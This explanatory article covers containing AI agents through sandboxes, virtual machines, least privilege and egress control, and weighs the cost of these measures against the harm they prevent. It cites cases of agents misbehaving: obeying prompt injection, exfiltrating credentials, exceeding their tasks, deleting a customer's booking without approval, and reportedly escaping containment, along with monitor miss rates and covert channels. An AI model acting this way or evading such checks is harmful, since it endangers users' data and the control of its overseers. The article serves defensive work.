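# Containing advanced AI systems: how to limit the damage they can do, and why competing companies adopt the limits late

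## What containment is and where the idea comes from

In AI safety, containment means setting up the environment an AI system runs in so that the harm it causes cannot exceed a set limit, whatever the system does. The restrictions are built into the computers, networks and accounts around the AI model, so they do not depend on the model behaving well. Computer security researchers worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1970s for ordinary programs. In the 2010s, a few writers on AI applied these ideas to AI systems that did not yet exist, and since about 2025 companies have needed them for products they sell.

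An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can run code, use files and networks, and act over many steps. One example is Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic that runs on a programmer's own computer. When asked to fix a failing test, it reads the project's files, enters commands in the shell (the text interface for operating a computer), fetches a software package from the internet, edits the code and runs the test again. It may work like this for hours. Unless somebody restricts it, it has the same access as the programmer, so it could delete anything the programmer could. The computer very likely also holds credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right of access), and some of these may open the employer's databases.

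The blast radius of such an agent is the most damage that can follow if it fails or an attacker takes it over. An attacker can take over an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them. Engineers can reduce the blast radius by running the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to everything outside it. A stronger version is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that a program called a hypervisor separates from the real computer. Egress control sets rules on which data may leave the environment and where it may go, often through an allowlist, a list of the only destinations permitted. Engineers can also keep the credentials outside the environment. When these measures work, they reduce the unrestricted assistant's blast radius,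 which includes the databases, to more or less the project folder.

### Containment, alignment and monitoring

Containment restricts what a model can do. Alignment, by contrast, is the attempt to give a model the right goals, mostly through training. Monitoring means watching what the model does so that a person or another program can step in. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk from an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which containment limits. According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents become more capable and companies give them more access.

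Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how well training and monitoring work on their own. Claude Code at first asked its user to approve every command, file change and network connection, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw. An automatic checker now does part of this work, but it catches only about 83% of overeager actions before they take effect. Training also fails some of the time. In a test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on about 0.1% of single attempts, and 5–6% of the time when they could adapt and try a hundred times.

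A model can also cause harm without any bad intent. During an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a set of routine-looking instructions, including one to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. Because the instructions came from the legitimate user, the safeguards in the model had nothing abnormal to detect, and Anthropic comments that a human contractor would have done the same. Blocking outgoing connections or keeping the credential file out of the agent's reach would have prevented the loss regardless of anyone's intentions.

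Containment is not a substitute for alignment. A perfectly contained coding assistant can still write bad code, which people will then take out of the sandbox and use. Engineers therefore aim for defence in depth, meaning several independent protections, so that one failure does not remove them all.

### From military secrecy to computer security

The idea of limiting damage in advance is older than computers. Under the military's need-to-know rule, a person with clearance for a given level of secrets may see a particular secret only if their duties require it. Intelligence services also put some material into compartments, which even people with the highest clearance cannot see until someone admits them. The people who design these rules assume that someone will eventually talk, so they limit how much any one person can reveal. Similarly, a compartment in a computer system is a part walled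 off so that its failure does not spread to the others.

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked how to impose such limits on a program. His *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on confidential data. The service may fail to do what its owner promised, and Lampson saw no general technical remedy for that short of certifying the program. It may also leak the data to its owner, generally without any sign that it has done so. Lampson concentrated on leaks and defined the confinement problem as how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. His distinction between broken promises and leaks roughly anticipates the one between alignment and containment. He also remarks that confinement is a constraint someone can impose when a program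 runs, not an intrinsic property of the program.

Lampson rejected total isolation, in which a confined program may call no other program, as impractical. It would forbid even requests to the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages files and processor time, because innocent-looking requests can leak data. His rule instead lets a confined program call programs that the customer trusts, and requires any other program it calls to be confined too. This works only if the trusted part is correct. Engineers now use the term "trusted computing base" for the hardware and software that must work correctly for a boundary to hold.

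Confinement is hard to get right because information can leak by unexpected routes. Some of Lampson's examples use storage, such as a file that the service's owner can read later. One uses a legitimate output, the bill for the service, since the amount charged can encode data. Others use what Lampson named covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the load that a program places on the machine. For both bills and covert channels, the remedy was to let the customer dictate what goes into them. Lampson conceded that enforcing this might be demanding, and suggested a less demanding option for customers who could accept some leakage: limiting how much information a channel can carry. A strict format for bills, for example, would cut that leak to a few bits or tens of bits. This option already involves deciding how much harm is tolerable and designing the system to stay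 within that limit.

Two years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The paper explains that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so designers needed rules that would tend to make the flaws fewer and less serious. Two of the eight principles matter most for AI agents.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder say its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, and they give military need-to-know as an example. (Saltzer's 1974 wording, quoted in lecture slides by Seamons (2017), covered programs and "privileged" users, and the 1975 version extended the rule to all users.) Under this rule, the coding assistant can access one project folder but not the rest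 of the disk. In current usage, the access also ends when the task does.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. Any shortcut that relies on an earlier permission check is suspect, because the permission may have changed since. Least privilege can't be enforced without complete mediation, because a restriction that covers only some routes to a file does little to limit access.

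Several of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles also apply to AI agents. They wanted access to be refused unless explicitly permitted, and their reasoning still supports allowlists. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. They also wanted to minimize the mechanisms that all users depend on, since each one is a potential path between users. With agents, the concern is a shared service, such as a store of software packages used by several separated environments. Finally, they wanted protections to be easy for people to apply correctly, a standard that Claude Code's stream of approval requests seems not to have met.

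### Early proposals for AI

Writers on AI applied confinement to a program that might be smarter than the people confining it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the "oracle", an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Their analysis, which LessWrong's *Oracle AI* summarises, covers physical isolation or "boxing", which questions are safe to ask, and the chance that the oracle would manipulate the people around it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Lampson's bill helps to explain why. An oracle design closes every channel except the answers, which are a legitimate channel like the bill. Lampson's remedy for such a channel was to have the customer dictate its contents, but this doesn't work for an oracle, because a customer who could dictate the answers would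 have no reason to ask.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, has a narrower aim, which is to contain a system during testing rather than permanently. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities about as broad as a person's. Careful developers would want to test such a system before using it, but testing a dangerous system is itself dangerous. The paper examines what kind of container would let developers run tests safely and reliably without knowing the system's motives or abilities, and surveys the mechanisms that ordinary computer security could supply.

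### What changed when companies sold agents

The early proposals assumed that an AI would begin in a box, and that the difficult decision was whether to let it out. Commercial agents instead had outside access from the start, because a product such as a coding assistant is of limited use without files, a shell and a network connection.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents to an operating system without its defences. (Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode.) Within about three years, agents gained the ability to manage files, start processes, use networks, load extensions and keep memory between sessions. Operating-system designers developed the matching protections over five decades, assuming that a running program might be hostile, but the makers of agents treated the model as a cooperative component. Li and colleagues looked in agents for 116 mechanisms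 described in operating-system textbooks. They found that 11 had a full equivalent and 65 were missing, and that most of the missing mechanisms were protections.

That tally counts trivial and vital mechanisms equally, and it covers only the inside of the agent. A sandbox around the whole agent can still limit the damage. But the comparison shows how far practice has moved from the rules of the 1970s. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, but agents write notes for later use. Complete mediation requires a checker that the program can't bypass or alter. A rule in an agent's instructions doesn't meet that requirement, because it works only if the model follows it.

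Anthropic reports that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. Using a model inside the company that made it is called internal deployment. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how agents escaped containment in 2026 at OpenAI, another frontier company (one that trains models at or near the highest level of capability).

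### Whether containment should come first

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, argues that containment must come before alignment. In 2023 he used "containment" broadly, telling Marketplace that people should be able to slow or stop a technology at any stage of its development or deployment (*It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says*, 2023). Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) shows that he included ethical values and government licensing as well as engineering. Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) uses a narrower sense, closer to that of engineers. Containing a system means securing and controlling it, while aligning it means making it care enough about humans not to harm them. A system that keeps improving itself would need both permanently.

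Soon afterwards, in January 2026, LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman warns industry against rushing AI development* reported that he put safety and containment ahead of full alignment. *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes a post on X in which he wrote that without containment first, alignment is "the equivalent of asking nicely". This order makes practical sense, because discovering a fault in a model's goals is of little use unless the developer can stop the model and correct it. Imperfect containment also seems less dangerous than imperfect alignment, since a sandbox with a gap in it still prevents many accidents, while a very powerful system with almost the right goals could conceivably do enormous harm.

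Opponents of this view think containment only buys time for alignment work. They expect that no boundary will hold indefinitely against a system far more capable than the people who built it. They can also argue that a contained system is useful only if people act on its output, so it affects the outside world even if its code stays contained, and that one developer's containment does not restrict a rival's system. If they are right, a company that perfects its sandboxes while alignment research makes no progress has only postponed the problem. The disagreement is mostly about future systems. Both sides would presumably want containment now for a coding assistant that someone can trick into posting a password.

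Suleyman's own statements are consistent with some of this. In December 2025 he called both containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. A year later he went further, telling Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as reported in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Taken literally, that makes alignment a condition of building at all, but developers can seldom tell whether a system is aligned until they have built and tested some version of it. They need somewhere safe to run those tests, which is why Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy argued for a container in 2016.

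## Deciding how much damage is acceptable

Whoever sets the limit that containment enforces needs to know how much damage the agent could do without it. The potential damage is often greater than the agent's job suggests, because an agent can usually act through the systems around it as well as through its own tools.

### Listing what the agent can reach

The first step is to list everything the agent can read, change, spend and send. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) treats an agent as a combination of a model, its tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the privileges the agent holds. The environment is easy to overlook. A program on a cloud server tends to inherit the server's credentials, its connections to internal services and its right to alter shared files, so an agent often has access that nobody decided to give it.

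For a coding assistant at a software company, part of the inventory might look like this:

| The agent can | Directly | Through another system | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Project files | Error logs that contain passwords | Attackers get into other systems |
| Change | Source code | A pipeline that installs code on live servers | The service fails and customers lose data |
| Spend | A prepaid computing budget | A company account that pays automatically | A bill as large as the account allows |
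| Send | Messages to colleagues | A public code-sharing site | Confidential code becomes public for good |

The third column is the hardest to fill in. For example, a build pipeline runs automated jobs that test and deploy new code, and those jobs often hold credentials for the live systems. If an agent in a tight sandbox is allowed to start the pipeline, it effectively has some of the pipeline's access. Goel also describes company-wide assistants with their own broad credentials, so an employee can ask them for documents the employee isn't allowed to open.

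Goel tested four such weaknesses on a simple agent built with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, running each set-up ten times without defences. The agent went beyond its task in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the weakness. The lowest rate was for using the command shell when the task only called for reading and writing files. Ten runs of a deliberately exposed set-up can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they are a good reason to assume that an agent will sometimes use whatever access it has.

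Each entry then needs a worst outcome, and a common scale makes the outcomes easier to compare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Combinations of permissions need a score too, since a system that can both read confidential files and contact any website can do far more harm than a system that can do only one of these.

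Many entries will turn out to be unnecessary for the task, and the company can remove them. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government cyber agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The harder decisions concern access that is both useful and dangerous. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the aim as the tightest sandbox that still lets the agent do its task.

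### Three sources of risk

Anthropic divides the risks from agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attack. Misuse includes both deliberate harm and carelessness, such as running a destructive command without understanding it.

Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. In August 2026, ASD issued a notice about one such incident (ASD, 2026). GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* recounts that an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request, without the user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. Anthropic notes that better models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, so progress in training doesn't necessarily reduce misbehaviour.

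Outside attackers can use prompt injection or attack the software around the model. ASD gives the example of an agent that monitors a mailbox and reads a phishing email with instructions to download malware.

These failures have different causes, but they end in the same few ways, with a program reading a file, deleting a record or sending a message. A boundary that blocks the action doesn't have to identify the cause. Anthropic points out that if a credential never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it, whether the problem started with the user, the model or an attacker. Training and monitoring, by contrast, depend on recognising that something is wrong, which they failed to do in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise.

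One limit can therefore cover all three sources, but it has to be strong enough for the most determined of them. A restriction that stops honest mistakes may not stop a skilled attacker (the next section compares types of sandbox on this point). A user intent on misuse can also remove the limit if they can change the settings, so an administrator should control the settings for dangerous access.

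### Weighing frequency against size

A simple formula helps in deciding how much a restriction is worth:

**expected loss = probability of failure × loss per failure**

A company's expected yearly loss is the number of tasks it gives its agents, multiplied by the chance that a task goes badly wrong and by the average cost of a failure. Suppose a company gives its agents 200,000 tasks a year, one in 10,000 goes badly wrong, and each failure costs $5 million. The company can expect 20 failures a year and a loss of $100 million. These figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare two remedies.

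| Remedy | Failures a year | Loss per failure | Expected loss a year | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $5 million | $100 million | – |
| Halve the failure rate | 10 | $5 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cut the reachable loss | 20 | $50,000 | $1 million | $99 million |
| Both | 10 | $50,000 | $0.5 million | $99.5 million |

The comparison is uneven, because one remedy halves the failure rate and the other divides the loss by a hundred. The formula treats the two factors alike, so cutting failures a hundredfold, to one in a million, would also save $99 million. The case for reducing the loss is mostly practical. Removing a system's access to a live database can greatly shrink the possible loss in an afternoon, whereas making the system a hundred times more reliable is usually slow.

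A low failure rate also takes a long time to prove. A company would need about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that its system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, and about three million to be equally confident of less than one failure in a million. The result would hold only while the tasks and the attackers stayed much the same. The damage a system could do is easier to estimate, because most of it follows from the inventory of what the system can reach.

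Restrictions also limit what an agent can do. In this example they save an average of $495 per task, so they are worthwhile unless they reduce the average task's value by more than $495.

### What the average hides

An expected loss of $100 million a year could consist of twenty losses of $5 million each, which a large company can budget for. It could also be a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. The formula gives the same answer for both, and the second risk probably won't appear in the company's records, since a disaster that happens once a century is unlikely to have happened yet. A company therefore needs a limit on the worst single loss as well as a target for the average.

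Some losses don't belong in an expected-loss calculation. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic defines a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. It makes more sense to ensure the agent can't cause harm on that scale than to trade such harm against productivity. A company's own accounts are also a poor guide, because outsiders would bear much of the loss.

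The average also leaves out what happens when many copies fail together. Agents that run the same model share its weaknesses, so one faulty update could affect thousands of them on the same day. In the example, even with the loss per failure cut to $50,000, a fault that spoiled one day's tasks (about 550) would cost roughly $27 million, compared with the $1 million the formula predicted for the whole year. To prevent this, the company needs a limit on what all its agents can do together, such as a shared spending cap, as well as a limit on each agent.

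Insurers worry about the same problem. Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at the insurance broker Aon, said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. A later report that he co-wrote compares the danger to the September 11 attacks, after which insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the losses. Critics cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* note that AIUC, a firm connected with the report, stands to gain if the market for specialist AI insurance grows. The warning is still sound, because insurance works by pooling mostly independent losses.

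### Why approving each action is a weak substitute

The 93% approval rate in Claude Code was an early sign that having a person approve each risky action is a poor substitute for limiting an agent's access. By August 2026 the rate had reached 97%, Anthropic reports, although the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. Users seem willing to object when they have something substantial to read, but much less so when they are asked to approve one shell command after another.

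Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers to measure directly how much attention people pay to permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Early in a session they stopped about 17% of such commands, but after 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally does. But real users often turn permission prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them entirely.

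Anthropic's automatic reviewer is a separate AI model that reads the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's commentary, so the agent can't influence it with a persuasive excuse. In the testers' study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer caught 83% of 52 real overeager actions (those that go beyond what the user would have approved). With so few cases, the true miss rate, measured at 17%, could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), for example, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

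A stricter reviewer would miss fewer overeager actions but interrupt people more often. The system's quick first check, used alone, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second check reviews whatever the first one flags, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because people would otherwise face constant interruptions again.

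In the example of the 20 failures, reviewers as inattentive as the testers would reduce the expected loss from $100 million to about $86 million, and an automatic reviewer that caught 83% of failures would reduce it to $17 million. By itself, cutting the reachable loss to $50,000 per failure would reduce the expected loss to $1 million, and adding the automatic reviewer would reduce it to $170,000. These comparisons are rough because the catch rates come from different tests. Either kind of review only reduces the number of failures, and each failure that is approved still costs the full $5 million unless something else limits the loss.

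Human reviewers are probably most useful when they have very little to review. Huang and Zhou describe fixed rules that refuse the most dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send only the rest to a person. The rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Similarly, Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

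### Choosing not to deploy

If the worst possible damage is still too great after every practical restriction, the company can keep the agent out of use or give it to fewer people. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

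Anthropic later described the model's blast radius as too high for release. The concern was that customers could use the model's findings to attack other people's computers, outside any environment Anthropic controlled. A better sandbox would have done little to prevent this, so restricting the customers was the more effective limit.

The decision was a judgement call. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require the company to hold the model back, according to the model's system card, a document that describes its abilities and risks. The card also rates the catastrophic risks as low. A company that followed only such a policy could have released the model. Anthropic also did not keep the model out of use altogether. Its staff had been working with an early version since 24 February. Before that, the company had held its first 24-hour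 review to check that a model would not damage its internal systems.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations and wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). One week later it released Claude Fable 5. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that this was the first Mythos-class model open to everyone. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass those requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

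In the formula's terms, the April decision restricted who could cause the loss, while the June release relied on making misuse less likely. The underlying model was no less capable. Testers in an external programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. The safeguards may well have been good enough, but Anthropic gave no figure in its April announcement for the damage it would tolerate, so outsiders have little way of telling whether the safeguards improved quickly or the company accepted more risk.

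Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access resumed the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company has kept the same division in its newer models, offering Fable 5.2 with safeguards and reserving Mythos 5.2 for organisations it has vetted (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

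## Choosing the walls around the system

A company that deploys an agent needs a way to enforce limits on what it can do. The options differ in how much software separates the agent's code from the rest of the computer, and in how much of that software must be free of serious bugs. Most of them depend mainly on the kernel, the core of an operating system. To open a file or send a message, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, and the kernel can block it. But a kernel is a very large program, and a single bug in it may undo every restriction it enforces.

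### Walls that share a kernel

In a process sandbox, the computer's ordinary kernel refuses some of a program's system calls. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built one for AI agents from standard Linux features. Before a command starts, Sandlock gives the kernel fixed rules, such as which folders the command may change. A supervising program outside the sandbox decides cases that depend on what the command does while running, such as which address it tries to contact. The kernel, the supervisor and the software that runs the agent must all work correctly, and Wang and Zheng do not try to stop attacks that exploit kernel bugs.

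This wall adds by far the least overhead. Sandlock added about 5 ms to a command's startup time, and a database ran at full speed inside it. The supervisor enforces its memory limit by counting the memory a program requests, which Wang and Zheng consider good enough for buggy code but not for a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine. For hostile programs on a computer that several customers share, they recommend a small virtual machine instead.

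A container gives a program its own set of files and its own view of the network and of other running programs. In the same tests, Docker, the best-known container software, took roughly a quarter of a second to run a trivial command, about 44 times as long as Sandlock, and the database ran at about 76% of its normal speed. A container is not clearly stronger than a process sandbox, because all the containers on a machine share its kernel. A kernel bug can expose the machine and every container on it, as Moore and Zenla (2025) explain in *Goldilocks Isolation*, which examines seven flaws from 2022–2024 that let programs escape from containers. Moore and Zenla work for a company that sells a rival product, but Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, also ranks containers below small virtual machines.

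Programs that share a kernel can affect one another even without a bug. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes an experiment in which one program used memory heavily while up to seven others started beside it, one every ten minutes. In ordinary containers, the program slowed down as the others started, because they were all competing for memory from the same kernel. In small virtual machines it kept its speed, because each machine takes its memory from the host early on and then divides it up with its own kernel. Slowdowns matter for containment because one program can use them to signal to another, and Lampson's covert channels included this kind of signal.

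gVisor wraps a container in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. This program intercepts the agent's system calls and deals with many of them itself, so the agent has fewer ways to reach a bug in the real kernel. Both kernels still have to be trusted, since the real one remains underneath and all the containers share it.

How much gVisor slows a program depends on how often the program calls the kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which sets out a security design for healthcare agents, reports an extra 2–5 ms for each new network connection and 20–40% overhead on sequential file reads. The model behind such an agent takes 500–3,000 ms to respond, so users would hardly notice the added delay. A web server calls the kernel constantly, and in Moore and Zenla's tests one took 220 ms to handle a batch of requests under gVisor, compared with 15 ms under Docker.

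### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes complete control of it still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud service uses to run customers' code, creates small virtual machines that imitate only a few hardware devices. Each imitated device adds code that could contain a bug, so having fewer of them makes the wall easier to trust. Firecracker relies on a hypervisor built into Linux, so Moore and Zenla count the host computer's whole kernel as part of the trusted computing base. But the agent can't send ordinary system calls to the host's kernel, so it can't reach most of that kernel's bugs.

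Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026), in *Nanvix*, timed several walls on one server, using a tiny web program that sends back whatever it receives. These are their median times:

| Wall | First reply, including start-up | Later replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (an ordinary process) | 3.3 ms | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker | 1,055 ms (69 ms from a snapshot) | 0.24 ms |
| Nanvix | 28 ms | 0.33 ms |

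Firecracker starts slowly but then responds faster than gVisor, so the stronger wall may also have less overhead for long jobs. Starting Linux takes up most of the initial second, and a snapshot (a saved copy of a machine that has already started) avoids most of that delay. Nanvix, the team's own design, leaves files and networking to a second virtual machine that all of one customer's programs share. It shows that a strongly isolated system can start quickly, although programs need recompiling to run on it.

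How much the delay matters also depends on whether engineers isolate each command or the whole job. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 a minute, starting a fresh Firecracker machine for every command would take up about half of the agent's time, whereas starting a single machine for an hour-long job takes one second.

A full virtual machine runs a complete general-purpose operating system on a wide range of imitated devices. The hypervisor enforces the wall in the same way as for a small virtual machine, but a full one has more device code to trust, so its wall isn't necessarily stronger. Its advantage is that it runs ordinary software unchanged. Moore and Zenla cite 5% as the lowest slowdown earlier studies had measured for virtualization. Each machine also needs memory for its own operating system.

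The usual ranking of these walls is based on arguments about how much code people have to trust. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and finds that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. A company can therefore estimate only roughly how much safer a stronger wall will be, though it can find out quite precisely what the wall will cost.

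For individual users, the main drawback of a sandbox is inconvenience. Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that only 26 ran them in a sandbox, while 35 had never used one. Of those 35, 21 had never considered it and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Those who had tried one complained most about getting the network to work, setting up their tools and logins again, and moving files in and out. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts and university forums, so the figures are only a rough guide. But most respondents were engineers, and a third worked in security, so the general public probably uses sandboxes even less.

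Prasakis's own sandbox, a small virtual machine for Macs, is deliberately less strict to avoid these complaints. For example, it automatically shares the user's current folder, so a hostile agent could destroy anything in it. That seems a reasonable tradeoff if the alternative is an agent with access to the whole computer.

### Matching the wall to the user

Anthropic uses a different wall for each of its three main agent products. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files disappear after the session. Claude can't reach the user's computer, which limits the damage it can do but also rules out a lot of useful work. This wall mainly protects Anthropic's systems, and its customers from one another.

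After Claude Code users began approving requests almost automatically, Anthropic added a process sandbox based on features of macOS and Linux. Commands inside it can read files but can change only those in the workspace, and they have no network access by default. Most actions no longer needed approval, so permission prompts fell by 84%. The network restriction is particularly important because commands can read files broadly. Without it, a secret the agent has read could leave the computer.

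This sandbox is designed to let some commands run unrestricted. A process outside it determines whether to restrict each command, and a tired user may approve an exception without much thought. Anthropic accepted that risk because its typical user is a developer who can read shell commands and already installs untrusted software several times a week.

Claude Cowork does office work for people who mostly can't read shell commands. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line command that finds and deletes temporary files. A programmer can see what it will remove, but an office worker asked to approve it can only guess. Approval from someone who can't judge the action provides no protection, and may leave the employer thinking somebody checked. Anthropic concluded that such users need a fixed boundary, so it put Cowork in a full virtual machine. The machine can access only the folder the user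 selects and Claude's settings folder. Users can also share a folder as read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them.

However, good judgment depends on attention as much as knowledge, as Anthropic's study of paid testers showed. Programmers would therefore probably benefit from a firm boundary too, with prompts only for rare exceptions.

At first, Cowork's entire agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the agent loop, the program that sends requests to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results. Nothing outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all and couldn't help the user find out why. So Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and kept the agent's code execution inside the virtual machine.

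Anthropic says the effect on security is minimal because the virtual machine still restricts which files and network connections the agent's code can use. Two of the machine's isolation mechanisms work from outside its kernel, so they would hold even if the agent gained full control inside the machine. Still, the loop is now part of the trusted computing base. Anthropic also moved local connectors, programs that link Claude to other software such as a database, out of the virtual machine, partly because some had to run on the user's computer anyway. Administrators decide which connectors to allow, but the virtual machine no longer limits what those connectors can do.

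### Giving the enforcer its own machine

A restriction is only as secure as the program that enforces it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four agents of the same type as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can install extensions. In all four, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages, so an attacker who takes over the message processing may also be able to change the file rules.

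*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent and the enforcer in separate virtual machines. It protects both with confidential computing, in which the processor and its firmware keep a virtual machine's memory private even from the host computer's operating system and hypervisor. The team, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, was responding to incidents that had led OpenAI, among others, to re-examine its training environments.

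The agent's machine has no usable disk or network connection of its own. When the agent tries to open a connection, its request goes to the enforcer's machine, which checks it against the user's policy. If the policy allows the connection, the enforcer opens it and relays the data. File requests go through a similar check. The firmware lets the agent's machine share memory only with the enforcer's machine, so even an agent that controls its own kernel has to go through the enforcer.

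The enforcer also keeps a log and copies it to an outside record that accepts new entries but never alters old ones. Each new encrypted web connection waits until its entry is stored there. People no longer have to trust the host's operating system, but they must trust the processor, the firmware and everything in the enforcer's machine, including a complete Linux kernel.

In the prototype, data throughput over the socket connection between agent and enforcer was 51–70% lower than when both ran in one protected machine, though very short messages travelled slightly faster. Most file operations slowed by at most 14%, but throughput fell by 35% when a program forced every small write onto the disk before continuing.

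Whole tasks slowed down much less, because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each, and the average time rose from 85.7 seconds to 91.4 seconds with Airlock, or 7%. The log added another 4%. The 7% figure is imprecise because the agent takes a different number of steps on each run, and the disk-heavy tasks even finished 4% sooner with Airlock. Time spent on local work, which excludes waiting for the model and for outside services, is a better measure, and it rose by 28% per step.

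These figures come from a development board that emulated the necessary Arm technology in software, because no commercial processor with it was available. The team expects real hardware to reduce the overhead. But the figures exclude the overhead of the protection itself, because both sides of the comparison used protected machines.

Airlock doesn't check whether a permitted action is a good idea. An agent with permission to change a file can still fill it with nonsense, and an agent with access to an online service can misuse it. Some covert channels also remain, such as the timing of the agent's activity. Airlock doesn't protect against physical attacks or against someone stopping the system from running, and stored files need separate protection if an attacker might replace them with older versions. If an attacker takes control of the enforcer's own machine, the restrictions fail, and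 only the log entries already in the outside record remain reliable.

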